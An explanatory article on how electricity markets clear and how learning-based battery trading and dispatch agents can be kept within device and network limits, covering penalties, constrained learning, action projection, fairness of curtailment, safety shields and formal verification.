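# Safety and assurance of AI trading and dispatch agents in decentralized electricity markets

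## How electricity markets work and what AI agents do in them

An AI trading or dispatch agent is software that chooses bids, device schedules or market settings in an electricity market without a person approving each choice. Such agents bid large batteries into wholesale markets, decide when electric cars charge and, in research systems, set the price at which neighbours sell each other solar energy. Many work in decentralized electricity markets, where small producers and the owners of batteries and flexible loads trade directly or through an intermediary. Their safety is both an economic and an engineering matter, because a bid commits the agent's owner to a payment and to a physical flow of power at a particular place within a particular few minutes.

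A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators have to produce, from second to second, what consumers draw plus what is lost along the way. When they produce too little, the rotating machines on the grid slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its target (50 Hz in Europe and Australia, 60 Hz in North America). When they produce too much, the frequency rises. Small deviations are routine, but a large one trips protective equipment, which disconnects generators and customers and can turn a shortfall into a blackout. A system operator therefore monitors the balance at all times. *State of the energy market 2025*, a survey by the Australian Energy Regulator (AER), reports that the operator AEMO continuously monitors and adjusts generation in Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM), which serves around 11 million customers in five regions.

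### How a market clears

Each seller submits a bid stack, a list of the quantities it offers at successive prices. Market clearing is the calculation that turns all the stacks into accepted quantities and a price. The operator accepts offers in order from the lowest price to the highest until they cover demand. In a uniform-price market, every accepted seller receives the price of the last offer accepted.

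Suppose demand is 100 MW. Seller A offers 60 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh, the energy one megawatt delivers in an hour), seller B offers 50 MW at $40, and seller C offers 50 MW at $90. The operator takes all of A's 60 MW, 40 of B's 50 MW, and nothing from C. B's offer sets the price at $40 for both sellers, although A would have sold for $20. Over an hour, consumers pay $2,400 to A and $1,600 to B, a total of $4,000.

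Paying A twice what it asked lets it safely offer at its true cost, because its own offer does not determine what it earns as long as a more expensive seller sets the price. If each seller received only its own offer, A would have to guess the highest price that would still be accepted, and guessing too high could leave a cheap plant idle.

The example also shows how sharply prices can move. If demand rises to 115 MW, A and B together fall 5 MW short, so C enters and the price for everybody jumps to $90. A 15% increase in demand therefore raises the hourly bill from $4,000 to $10,350. The price also jumps to $90 if demand stays at 100 MW but B loses 15 MW of capacity, either because of a fault or because the owner holds it back to raise the price, which economists call withholding.

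Real stacks are longer, and sellers revise them all day. AEMO clears the NEM every five minutes, as Eschenbaum (2026) explains in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, a study of Australian battery bids. A seller sets up to ten prices for each unit by 12:30 p.m. the day before, and these prices are fixed for the whole trading day. The seller can still move megawatts from one price to another until the interval begins, provided it gives a brief, specific and verifiable reason. A trading day has 288 intervals, and a battery has ten price bands for charging and ten for discharging, so its bids contain 5,760 quantities a day before any revisions.

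A gas plant can offer at roughly the price of its fuel. A battery that sells energy now can't sell it later, so its cost of selling is the best price its owner could expect later. If the owner expects $300 in the evening peak, selling at $80 in the afternoon is a mistake, even if the battery charged at $10 around noon. Because this cost depends on a forecast, two batteries with the same state of charge (the energy stored at a given moment) but different forecasts will submit different stacks, and an outsider can't easily tell a cautious forecast from an attempt to push up the price.

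Battery operators sell standby capacity as well as energy. AEMO buys this capacity to hold the frequency near 50 Hz, and an operator that has agreed to raise a battery's output on request must keep some of its capacity free to do so. Capacity committed to one of these markets reduces what the battery can do in the other, so Eschenbaum treats bidding as a single optimisation problem across both.

### Network limits and imbalance charges

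The example so far has ignored the limits of transmission lines. Suppose seller A is in the west, B, C and all 100 MW of demand are in the east, and the line between them can carry only 30 MW. A can now deliver 30 MW, B delivers its full 50 MW, and C has to supply the remaining 20 MW. The local price is $90 per megawatt-hour in the east and $20 in the west, because that is what one more megawatt-hour would cost in each place. Eastern consumers pay $9,000 over the hour, while the sellers together receive $6,900. The $2,100 difference is the value of the scarce line capacity (30 MW times the $70 price gap), and market rules determine who gets it.

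Countries differ in how much of this their prices reflect. The NEM has a separate price for each of its five regions. Britain considered zonal prices but chose to reform its single national price instead, a decision explained in a January 2026 review by the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC). Under a single price, the example would clear at $40 everywhere, and the operator would then have to instruct A to produce less and B and C to produce more. British balancing instructions of all kinds rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000, according to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026). Even regional prices usually leave out local limits, such as that of a cable under a residential street, so an agent that watches only prices cannot know about them.

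Imbalance charges apply when the energy a party sold differs from what its meters record. In much of Europe, parties trade energy ahead of delivery. Afterwards, a settlement body compares each party's contracts with its meter readings, and the party pays or receives an imbalance price for the difference. Suppose an aggregator sells 10 MWh for one half-hour at $60 per MWh but delivers only 7 MWh. It collects $600 and must pay for the missing 3 MWh. If the imbalance price is $120 per MWh, the shortfall costs $360 and leaves $240, less than the $420 it would have earned by selling only 7 MWh. If the imbalance price is $50 per MWh, the shortfall costs $150 and leaves $450, which is more than the accurate sale would have earned.

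So the charge discourages overselling only when the imbalance price is above the sale price. Some markets also forbid deliberate imbalances, but an agent that learns only from profit will not take that rule into account unless somebody builds it in. In Australia, by contrast, sellers receive the spot price for the energy they actually generate, and a unit that departs from its dispatch instruction (the order setting how much a generator, battery or device should produce or consume in a period) breaches the market rules.

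### Markets below the wholesale level

A household with solar panels and a battery is a prosumer, meaning it both consumes and produces electricity. It is far too small to take part in a wholesale auction alone, but it can trade through three arrangements.

An aggregator gathers many small devices and offers them to the wholesale market as if they were one plant. It deals with the market on behalf of the households that own them. *How AI is redefining the future of VPPs*, an article by the Australian law firm Hamilton Locke, describes virtual power plants (VPPs) that combine thousands of devices in this way. Aggregators still lack full access to some markets. According to techUK, Britain's system operator plans to remove key barriers by the third quarter of 2027 for aggregators and suppliers that want to join its Balancing Mechanism, the market where it buys last-minute changes in output.

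In an energy community, neighbours share or trade energy locally and use the wider grid only for what remains. Zhang, Robu and colleagues (2023) put the typical size at 50 to 200 households on one low-voltage network in *Modelling the formation of peer-to-peer trading coalitions and prosumer participation incentives*. A central coordinator may match buyers and sellers, much as a wholesale operator does. In a fully peer-to-peer market, each prosumer instead chooses and negotiates with its own partners, and may prefer a friend to the best price. In both designs, a contract between two neighbours changes who pays whom but does not direct the power, which flows according to the physics of the network.

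Households benefit from local trade when their surpluses and shortages fall at different times. Two families with the same panels and the same working hours have little to sell each other. Zhang and colleagues modelled both kinds of market on consumption data from two large British trials and found that each additional participant soon added less to the total benefit. With 30% of prosumers taking part, the community achieved 60% of the maximum possible gain, and with 50% it achieved 80%. Fewer than a tenth of the possible contracts were enough for most of the gain. This makes such a market easier to organise, but it also suggests that a community may have only a few dozen active traders, so one faulty agent would be a much larger share of the market than one faulty battery is in the NEM.

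### How a battery agent learns

A programmer can write an agent's rules by hand, have the agent optimise against a forecast, or train it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent controlling a battery might observe the battery's state of charge, the current price, the hour and a forecast, then choose to charge, discharge or wait. Its reward might be the money earned in each interval, minus an allowance for wear. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy over a very large number of intervals, nearly always in a simulator, because early mistakes on a real battery would be expensive.

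The difficulty is that a good action may look bad at first. Charging costs money now and pays off only in the evening. One common method, Q-learning, handles this by keeping an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each situation and correcting it after every step:

*new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)*

Here α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent spends $30 charging a battery, so its reward is −30, and estimates that the stored energy is worth $80. With γ at 0.99, this experience puts the value of charging at −30 + 0.99 × 80 = 49.2. If the old estimate was 40 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 40 + 0.1 × (49.2 − 40) = 40.92. After enough repetitions, the estimated value of charging at midday reflects the value of the evening peak.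 A deep Q-network (DQN) learns in the same way but uses a neural network instead of a table, because a table with a row for every combination of price, charge and forecast would be impossibly large.

*Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Transformers for Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shah, Barrett and Mason, 2025) describes ten agents of this kind, trained for a simulated Finnish community of four dairy farms and six households. Each agent observed its own load, solar generation and battery charge, along with forecasts of load and generation and a measure of their uncertainty. It chose among eight actions, such as "charge and buy" or "discharge and sell".

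The reward was a score made up of hand-set points and did not directly include money. An agent that sold surplus energy from a nearly full battery earned 0.75 points at the peak tariff and 0.5 points at other times. Charging with bought energy at the peak tariff earned nothing. These points encourage sensible behavior, but they depend on the circumstances of a trade and not on its size, so selling 0.1 kWh earns as much as selling 5 kWh. A gap between the score an agent is trained to raise and the result its designers want is called reward misspecification. Whether this gap does any harm depends on what the agents learn to do. A reward in dollars would close it but open others, as the profitable shortfall in the imbalance example shows.

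### Three jobs for an agent

People use the word "agent" for three different jobs, and an error in each falls on different people.

A trading agent chooses bids for an owner, who is the first to lose money when it makes a mistake. It may sell the battery's stored energy too cheaply in the afternoon, or promise more than the battery can deliver and incur an imbalance charge. Its bids can also cost other people money by moving the clearing price. In the three-seller market, a few megawatts made the difference between a price of $40 and a price of $90 for everyone.

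A dispatch agent controls devices such as car chargers and heaters, so its errors can cause harm that a refund does not undo. A driver may find the car uncharged, or a family may come home to a cold house. If the agent switches on many devices at once, it can overload a transformer and cut off power to neighbours who never agreed to its use.

A market-setting agent fixes the terms on which others trade, or decides who gets supply when there isn't enough for all. In the community of Shah and colleagues, this agent is a central auctioneer that follows a formula and does not learn. It sets one price for sellers and another for buyers based on the ratio of local supply to local demand. Suppose the grid sells energy at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and buys it at 5 cents, and local supply covers half of local demand. The formula then gives sellers 8 cents and charges buyers 14 cents, which is the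 average cost of buying half the energy locally at 8 cents and half from the grid at 20 cents. If the auctioneer wrongly takes the ratio to be 0.8, every seller's price falls to 5.9 cents. Buyers pay 8.7 cents, but the energy actually costs 12.9 cents on average, so somebody has to cover a shortfall of 4.2 cents for every kilowatt-hour that buyers consume. Participants could not have avoided this by bidding more carefully.

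One program often does more than one of these jobs. For example, "discharge and sell" is both a trade and a dispatch decision, and some commercial bidding software for batteries also controls the plant. The distinction still matters when judging evidence, because a year of good profits is a reason to trust a program's trading but very little evidence that it avoids overloading a transformer or harming a neighbour.

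### What runs in real markets and what runs in simulation

Large batteries provide the strongest evidence of agents operating in a real market. Battery capacity in the NEM rose from 2.2 GW to 6.1 GW during 2025, according to ESD News' *Renewables easing wholesale electricity market pressure*, which reports figures from the Australian regulator. Owners generally use an autobidder, commercial software that computes and submits the batteries' bids. Eschenbaum linked 42 batteries to 11 autobidder providers, two of which, Tesla and Fluence, run most of the capacity whose provider is known. The links were collected by hand, but the bids are market data, so the evidence of real use does not depend on vendors' descriptions of their products.

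Accounts differ on how much control owners keep. Declan Kelly defends the software in a RenewEconomy opinion piece, *It's been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*. He writes that every large battery in the NEM uses some kind of bidding platform, and that the owner still imposes its own strategy and constraints. Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely override the bids, because the calculation is too complex and the intervals too short. Both can be right, because an owner can set the charge limits, risk appetite and warranty conditions and then never look at an individual bid. Software used this way is an agent by the definition used here, since nobody approves each choice.

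Autobidders do not necessarily learn. Eschenbaum describes programs that forecast prices and then optimise charging, discharging and bids within the owner's settings. Conventional optimisation can do all of this without reinforcement learning (RL), so the spread of autobidders shows that automated bidding is established, but not how many of these products use RL. AER (2026) found no sign of sustained market power across the NEM in its latest performance review, but reported that automation and battery bidding are making conduct harder to assess.

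AI is also used outside the laboratory to dispatch small devices. Energy Systems Catapult's *New report tracks AI’s role in delivering decarbonisation* describes a government-funded review which found that AI for network flexibility and electric-vehicle charging already has national-scale impact in Britain. The finding covers "AI" in a broad sense and concerns decarbonisation, so it does not show how many of these systems act without approval or how often they go wrong.

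AI control of the grid itself is less advanced. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), prepared for the British government, describes the use of AI across the energy system as "partial rather than systemic". It draws on around 80 survey responses, four roundtables and more than 40 interviews. Many promising applications remain in trials, and Yu judged that autonomous execution of grid functions was not mature or common anywhere in the world. The UK government has set out a vision of an energy system that largely runs itself, with agents representing every asset, but it expressly presents this as a scenario for testing today's rules, not as a prediction.

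The evidence is even weaker for learning agents in peer-to-peer markets. Zhang and colleagues used real consumption data but modelled the trades. They noted that much of the earlier work had relied on small simulations, often without real demand data. Shah and colleagues report that their agents raised revenue from electricity sales by 44.7% when peer-to-peer trading was available, and cut purchase costs by up to 3.2%. Those agents trained and traded in a simulator, with simulated solar output and synthetic household loads. The results are a reason to run a field trial, but they don't show how such agents behave when a meter fails or a household unplugs its battery. It is also unknown how many learning agents already trade for real households.

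## Physical feasibility: limits an agent must respect and ways to enforce them

A trade or dispatch is physically feasible if the devices behind it can deliver the energy and the network can carry it. A battery's owner can check the battery alone, but whether the network can carry the energy depends on what the neighbours do in the same few minutes. An agent can therefore respect every limit of its own battery and still help to overload the local network.

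### What a device can deliver

Suppose a home battery holds 2 kWh and delivers 95% of the energy it discharges. It can supply 1.9 kWh, so if its agent sells 4 kWh, the owner must buy the other 2.1 kWh at the imbalance price.

The battery's power rating adds another limit. A battery rated at 3 kW can deliver at most 1.5 kWh in half an hour, however much it holds. For any one period,

*deliverable energy = min(η × (E − E_min), P_max × Δt)*

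Here E is the stored energy, E_min is the reserve the owner wants to keep, η is the discharge efficiency, P_max is the power rating and Δt is the length of the period. A fixed η is an approximation, because batteries are less efficient at low power. If the 2 kWh battery discharges slowly at 80% efficiency, it supplies 1.6 kWh, and an agent that uses the 95% figure oversells by 0.3 kWh. To avoid this kind of error, *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), a simulation of up to 1,000 home agents, gives each battery an efficiency curve fitted to measurements.

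Their simulator also separates the power an agent commands from the power the battery delivers. If a command would take the battery below empty, the simulator stops it at empty and calculates the delivered power from the energy that left the battery. Real batteries stop in much the same way, so overselling doesn't damage them, but the sale is still binding. A training simulator must therefore reward the agent for the energy delivered rather than the energy commanded, or the agent will learn to sell energy that doesn't exist.

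In Shah and colleagues' simulated Finnish community, the scoring rules account for the battery limit by giving "discharge and sell" no points when the battery is below 20%. This gives the agent a reason to choose something else but does not block the action, and many harmless actions also score zero. The rules have no term for voltage or line loading.

Some limits apply only later, but an agent has to plan for them in advance. A car that needs 21 kWh by 7 a.m. from a 7 kW charger has to start charging by 4 a.m. If it hasn't started by 5 a.m., no action can deliver the full charge in time. For a similar reason, *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou, 2025) requires each battery to end the day at least half full. Without such a rule, an agent that trains on single days will empty the battery every evening, because it gets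 no reward for saving energy for the next morning.

### What the network can carry

Actions that are feasible for each agent can be infeasible together. Suppose ten homes each have the permission and equipment to export 5 kW, but the feeder they share (the cable that connects them to the rest of the grid) can carry only 40 kW. If all ten export at once, they push 50 kW through it, 25% more than its limit. The cable overheats, or a fuse blows and the whole street loses power. No agent could predict this from its own meter, and someone has to decide which homes must cut their exports to remove the excess 10 kW.

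Voltage often causes trouble before the cable overheats, especially on long lines. Engineers usually express it "per unit", with 1.0 as the normal level, and the studies discussed here commonly allow 0.95 to 1.05. Along a line from point *i* to point *j*, leaving out a small term for losses,

*V_j² = V_i² − 2 × (r × p + x × q)*

Here r and x are the line's resistance and reactance, p is the real power flowing towards *j*, and q is the reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but still affects the voltage. When the homes at *j* export, p is negative and their voltage rises. If r and x are both 0.05 and the voltage at *i* is 1.0, exports of 0.8 (in per-unit power) raise the voltage at *j* to 1.039, and exports of 1.1 raise it to 1.054, which is above the limit. If the homes' inverters also absorb 0.2 of reactive power, the voltage falls to 1.044 and nobody has to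 cancel a sale. Some violations can therefore be fixed without reducing exports, but an agent that controls only real power has to reduce them.

A peer-to-peer market that ignores these relations will accept trades the network can't carry. *Online distributed optimization for spatio-temporally constrained real-time peer-to-peer energy trading* (2025) compares the same simulated market with and without network limits. The market without limits accepted trades that could push voltages out of range. When the limits were applied, it declined some trades between the 10th and 15th hours of the day, and the power on a critical line stayed within its normal range.

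### When every agent follows the same price

A street cable can have less capacity than the sum of every household's maximum demand because people cook, wash and charge their cars at different times. Automated agents remove some of this variation in timing. If the price drops at midnight and ten agents each start a 7 kW charger, a cable rated for 40 kW has to carry 70 kW, even though each agent did what its owner wanted.

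Zhou and colleagues measured a synchronized response of this kind in a simulation of 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators on the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test network with 123 connection points. Each device had its own neural network and could not communicate with the others after training. It saw eight local quantities, including the local voltage and the import and export prices, which came from a British tariff that changes every half hour. The researchers first trained the agents with no signal about voltage violations. On one test day, the agents cut their demand or raised their output together during the afternoon price peak, and the highest voltage reached 1.0862, above the limit of 1.05.

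When the agents were then trained with a growing penalty for voltage violations, the highest voltage on the same day fell to 1.0595, and the worst violation shrank from 0.0362 to 0.0095. The day's operating cost rose from $4,452 to $4,724, or about 6%. The improvement was large for a modest increase in cost, but the voltage still exceeded the limit. The result also shows that agents can move together without sharing a neural network. The common price was enough, although here a single training procedure had produced all 1,000 networks.

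Synchronized response resembles herding, in which agents react to and copy one another. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe a scenario in which trading bots buy on an optimistic forecast, other traders follow the rising price, and the trade press reports the rise and attracts still more buyers. This is a thought experiment about price bubbles and contains no measurements of network loads. The ten chargers can synchronize without reacting to one another, because they need only the same clock and tariff. Hiding the agents' trades from one another might therefore weaken herding, but it would not help the feeder, whereas staggering the chargers' start times would.

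### Limits built into the agent, and penalties in its reward

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to make it impossible for the agent to express a forbidden action. In both *GradMAP* and the system of Mylonas and colleagues, the policy outputs a number between −1 and 1 for a battery, and the software multiplies it by the maximum power. The command therefore always stays within the battery's rating, provided the software has the correct rating. This works for a fixed limit on one device, but not for a limit that depends on what the neighbours do, unless everyone accepts a fixed share of the feeder's capacity.

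For those limits, many researchers add a penalty to the reward:

*training reward = profit − w × size of the violation*

The weight w is in effect a price for breaking the limit. Suppose exporting one more kilowatt-hour earns 30 cents and pushes the voltage 0.01 over its limit. With w at $20 per unit of voltage, the penalty is 20 cents, so the agent exports. With w at $40, the penalty is 40 cents, so it does not. But if the price of energy later rises to $1 per kilowatt-hour, exporting becomes worthwhile again. A weight that works on ordinary days can fail during a price spike, when every other agent also has the strongest reason to export.

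If w is raised too far, the agent becomes overly cautious and explores less, whereas too small a weight leaves persistent voltage violations (*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, 2026). *RL2* (2024), which uses a language model to adjust the penalties for an agent that manages a distribution network, contains an example of such violations. With one penalty function, the agent came very close to the lowest possible operating cost but had a poor safety record, and its voltage violation rate rose during training. Better penalty functions kept violations to a minimum at a slightly higher operating cost.

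The voltage violation rate in that work is the share of the network's connection points that are outside their voltage limits. On a network with 33 points, one point outside its limits gives a rate of 3%, whether it exceeds the limit by 0.001 or by 0.05. The rate can therefore be low even when one point has a serious violation, so the size of the worst violation is also worth asking for.

Penalties also appear in peer-to-peer trading. The agents in *LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Expert Workflow for Real-Time P2P Energy Trading* (2025) are penalized for voltage violations in addition to a weighted operating cost. *A Physics Informed Learning Augmented Framework for Grid-Aware P2P Energy Trading* (2026) instead trains a neural network to predict how much power the market should accept from participants, and penalizes the network both for prediction errors and for predicted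 amounts that violate voltage or line limits.

Penalties do not guarantee that any single action respects the physical limits. Training lowers the average penalty over the situations it includes, but in a new situation the agent still takes whatever action its policy computes. Penalties remain popular because they require no change to the learning algorithm and no extra computation when the agent runs.

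### A budget for violations

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) separates safety from profit. The designer defines a violation cost c, such as the minutes of overload in each period, and sets a budget d for it. The agent then has to solve

*maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d*

where r is the reward in each period and E means the average over all the days the agent might face. The usual way to solve this is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works like the penalty weight w but adjusts itself. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the agent improves its policy for the objective *reward − λ × (cost − d)*. In the second, the software updates the multiplier:

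*λ ← max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − d))*

Suppose the budget is 1 minute of overload a day, λ is 2 and α is 0.5. If the agent averages 3 minutes, λ rises to 3 and the penalty for violations increases. If the average later drops to 0.6 minutes, λ falls to 2.8. The designer only has to choose an acceptable amount of violation, which an engineer can determine, instead of guessing the right weight.

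If training converges and simulated days resemble real ones, the average constraint violation stays within the set limit. But a limit on the average still allows large violations on single days. If the limit is an average of 1 minute of overload a day, an agent that causes none for 99 days and 100 minutes on the hundredth complies, although the overload on that last day may burn out a transformer. Mylonas and colleagues object to earlier safe-learning systems for this reason.

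Setting the budget to zero requires the agent to find a policy that practically never violates a limit, because a cost that is never negative can't otherwise average zero. The multiplier pushes the agent towards such a policy but can't guarantee that it finds one. *GradMAP* uses a zero budget, so its multipliers never fall during training, but it still left the violation of 0.0095 described above. The multiplier can also be hard to control. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) calls one family of Lagrangian methods brittle because they need extensive tuning of the rate at which the multiplier changes (α in the formula), and reports frequent and large violations by other methods early in training. Those violations were harmless because they happened in a simulator, but similar ones would matter a great deal if an agent kept learning on a live network.

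When several batteries operate on one network, high voltage in one place and an overloaded line in another can occur at the same time. A combined penalty signals a violation but does not identify which limit was broken. In *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination*, Huang, Yang and Wang (2026) therefore trained separate critics (neural networks that estimate future totals) for profit, the size of voltage violations, the number of voltage violations and the size of line overloads, and combined the estimates only when updating the policy.

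They tested the method in simulation on standard networks with 33 and 69 connection points. To make the test difficult, they put solar panels at 80% of the points, which raised voltages at midday, and added electric cars, which lowered them at night. They report up to 80.5% less voltage violation than the tested baselines in the abstract, but about 50% less than all of them in the introduction. The two figures may refer to different comparisons. The method also had the fewest voltage violations and the smallest line overloads, and they call its operating cost competitive. All of these results are relative to other learning methods, so they show that the technique helps but not that a network operator could accept the remaining violations and overloads.

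The same caution applies to *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), where the agent changes how the lines of a network connect. The monthly voltage violation ratio was below 0.005 with the agent, compared with 0.015 to 0.043 with no intervention, which is a weak baseline.

### Correcting an action before it runs

Projection leaves the policy alone and corrects its output. If the agent proposes action a, the software executes the nearest feasible action instead:

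*minimise ‖a′ − a‖² over all a′ that satisfy the limits*

Projection replaces an infeasible proposal with the nearest feasible one and leaves a feasible proposal unchanged. If ten homes propose to export 5 kW each through a 40 kW feeder, the nearest feasible combination is 4 kW each. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) classes projection as an "instantaneous" and "hard" method because it applies at every step. It classes penalties and Lagrangian methods as "cumulative" and "soft".

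Finding the nearest feasible action requires knowing how each action affects the voltages. Network operators have the data to calculate this, but households and aggregators generally don't. Mylonas and colleagues therefore trained a model on past measurements to predict the voltage at every point from the agents' observations and actions. They made the model linear in the actions so that the software can reliably find the best correction.

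If the model is exact and a feasible action exists, every executed action respects the limits, even on the first day of training or with a terrible policy. This guarantee is much stronger than that of a CMDP, but both conditions can fail. Suppose the voltage limit is 1.05 and the model predicts 1.049, which is 0.004 too low. The action passes the projection, and the real voltage is 1.053. A designer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.005 can restore the guarantee by lowering the limit to 1.045, though this blocks some exports that would have been safe. For a model trained on data, however, only the largest error so far is known, and later errors may be larger. This can happen if the operator switches a line to another substation for repairs, because the model still describes the old network, or if a voltmeter is faulty.

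The second condition fails when the controlled devices have too little capacity to keep the grid within its limits. For example, if rooftop panels that no agent controls already push the voltage over its limit, and every battery is full, there is no feasible action to project onto. The designer has to decide in advance what the software should do in that case.

Projection also makes the system less decentralized than it looks. The voltage at any point depends on everybody's actions, so something has to collect all the proposals, calculate the correction and send back the results before any device acts. Mylonas and colleagues removed the network operator from this loop, but their method still needs a joint calculation. In *GradMAP*, devices act on local information alone, and nothing checks their combined effect beforehand.

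A system may strictly enforce only some of its limits. In the system of Mylonas and colleagues, the software scales the agents' output to respect their power ratings, the simulator keeps the stored energy within bounds, and projection enforces the voltage limits. But the system relies on penalties in the reward to make the batteries end the day half full and to limit how much a building reduces its consumption over the whole day. The batteries might therefore not be half full at midnight, even if the voltage never left its limits.

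If the software silently corrects every impossible command, the agent may never learn to stop issuing them. Zhou and colleagues found that it helped to keep penalizing commands that would overfill or overdrain a battery, even though their simulator already prevented the violations.

### Who gives up supply

For the ten identical homes, projection cuts everyone by 1 kW, which most people would call fair. The result changes when homes affect the network differently. Suppose two homes each want to export 5 kW. Each kilowatt from the near home raises the critical voltage by one unit, and each kilowatt from the far home raises it by two, because its power travels further along the line. Together they would raise it by 15 units, and the limit allows 12. Several cuts satisfy the limit:

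| Rule | Near home loses | Far home loses | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest feasible action | 0.6 kW | 1.2 kW | 1.8 kW |
| Smallest total loss | 0 kW | 1.5 kW | 1.5 kW |
| Equal cuts | 1.0 kW | 1.0 kW | 2.0 kW |

Projection cuts each home's solar output in proportion to how much one kilowatt from that home affects the voltage. If *s_i* is that effect, home *i* loses *s_i × excess ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + …)*. The far home therefore loses twice as much as the near one on every sunny day, only because of its location. Minimizing the total loss is even harsher on the far home. Equal cuts treat both homes alike but lose 0.5 kW more solar power than the most efficient rule.

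Efficiency matters because wasted solar energy usually means another generator runs instead. But efficient cuts can seem unfair to the far household, which paid as much for its panels as the near one and isn't responsible for the street's layout. A community could keep the efficient cuts and compensate the far home from the near home's earnings, since both benefit from the shared line. However, if the payment depends on how much a home claims it wanted to export, the home has a reason to exaggerate.

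Cutting every home's exports by the same percentage leaves the owner of a large solar array with a larger share of the feeder than the owner of a small one, which gives everybody a reason to install more than they need. An equal cap avoids this. With a cap of 4 kW, a home that would export 3 kW loses nothing, and one that would export 8 kW loses half. Software that approves requests in order of arrival gives the first eight of ten homes their full 5 kW and the last two nothing, so homes with faster internet connections have an advantage.

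Research on safe learning mostly leaves this choice open. Zhou and colleagues minimize the total cost for all homes and explicitly set aside fair allocation. That is sensible for studying a control problem, but a community that installs such an agent adopts a rule about whose supply to cut, even if nobody discussed it. Publishing the rule and each home's yearly losses would at least let residents object.

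### Shields and the problem of looking one step ahead

A shield checks each proposed action and blocks it if it is unsafe. It overlaps with projection, but it doesn't have to find the nearest safe action and can fall back on a fixed one, such as doing nothing. This makes it useful for decisions like disconnecting a line, which can't be scaled down. Some designs use a language model as the checker, but only an explicit physical calculation supports a guarantee of physical feasibility.

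Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield on simulated transmission grids, the high-voltage networks that carry power over long distances. Before each action, the shield simulates the next step and calculates the loading ρ of every line, where 1.0 is the line's limit. It approves the action only if

*max ρ(next state) ≤ ρ_max*

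In a stress test, Malik disconnected a line and let each controller run for up to 200 steps. The averages over 20 runs were:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the time to failure, but the average peak loading was still 14% above the limit the shield was supposed to enforce. These figures contradict Malik's description of safety as independent of the policy's quality. A possible explanation, based on the paper's appendix, is that the shield replaces a vetoed action with no action, which doesn't help if the outage has already overloaded a line. The two-level policy did much better with almost no vetoes, so most of its advantage came from proposing better actions.

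The evidence is also weak. It comes from a single-author preprint that still contains an instruction to insert the figures. On a larger grid, the learned policy alone survived all 200 steps with a peak loading of 0.88, about the same as the two-level policy with a strict filter (0.87). In these experiments, the shield's value depends heavily on whether something has already gone wrong.

Malik acknowledges that the shield looks only one step ahead. It can therefore approve an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a battery protects a feeder during the evening, when cars start charging. At 5 p.m. the price is high and the agent proposes to sell all the battery's stored energy. The sale passes the shield's test because no line is overloaded then or in the next step. At 7 p.m. the cars plug in and the feeder overloads, but the battery is empty, so every action the agent could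 take violates the limit.

A shield avoids this trap if it keeps the system within a set of states from which a safe path always exists. Engineers call such a set control invariant:

*for every state in the set, some action keeps the next state in the set, whatever the disturbance*

"Whatever the disturbance" means any disturbance on the designer's list, such as the loss of one line or up to eight cars charging at once. In the example, a full battery at 5 p.m. belongs to the set and an empty one does not, so the shield would block the sale. The set is hard to calculate for a large network, and the guarantee covers only the listed disturbances, so it does not hold if a ninth car charges at the same time.

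### What a proof would cover

Testing samples situations, and formal verification covers all the situations in a stated set with a proof. For a policy π, the claim to prove has the form

*for all states s in S and all disturbances w in W: loading(s, π(s), w) ≤ limit*

If each home's inverter caps its export at 4 kW, the ten homes together can't export more than 40 kW, whatever the agents have learned and whatever the market price is. This is easy to prove without simulating the grid or knowing how the neural networks work. The proof does assume that the feeder can carry 40 kW, that the inverters enforce the cap, and that nobody connects an eleventh home. The cap also wastes capacity when few homes are exporting. If only four homes have solar power to spare, they could safely export 20 kW, but the cap limits them to 16 kW.

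A less wasteful policy depends on observations, so its safety proof has to follow them through the neural network. One method passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to calculate the range of possible outputs, but the calculated range can be wider than the true one. For example, if a network calculates the same quantity between 0 and 1 twice and subtracts one copy from the other, the answer is always 0. A method that looks at each range separately can only establish that the answer lies between −1 and 1. It may therefore fail to prove that a safe network is safe. More precise methods need more computing time.

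The networks in *GradMAP* are tiny, with eight inputs and a single hidden layer of 16 neurons, so bounding any one network's output is realistic. Bounding the voltage is far harder, because it depends on 1,000 networks at once, through nonlinear equations, over a day of 96 steps. A proof would also not cover anything the model leaves out. *GradMAP* disregards limits on line current, for example, because voltage is usually the tighter constraint. On a short urban cable it might not be, and a valid proof about voltage would not stop the ten homes from overheating their feeder.

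### Oxford's SAGEflex project

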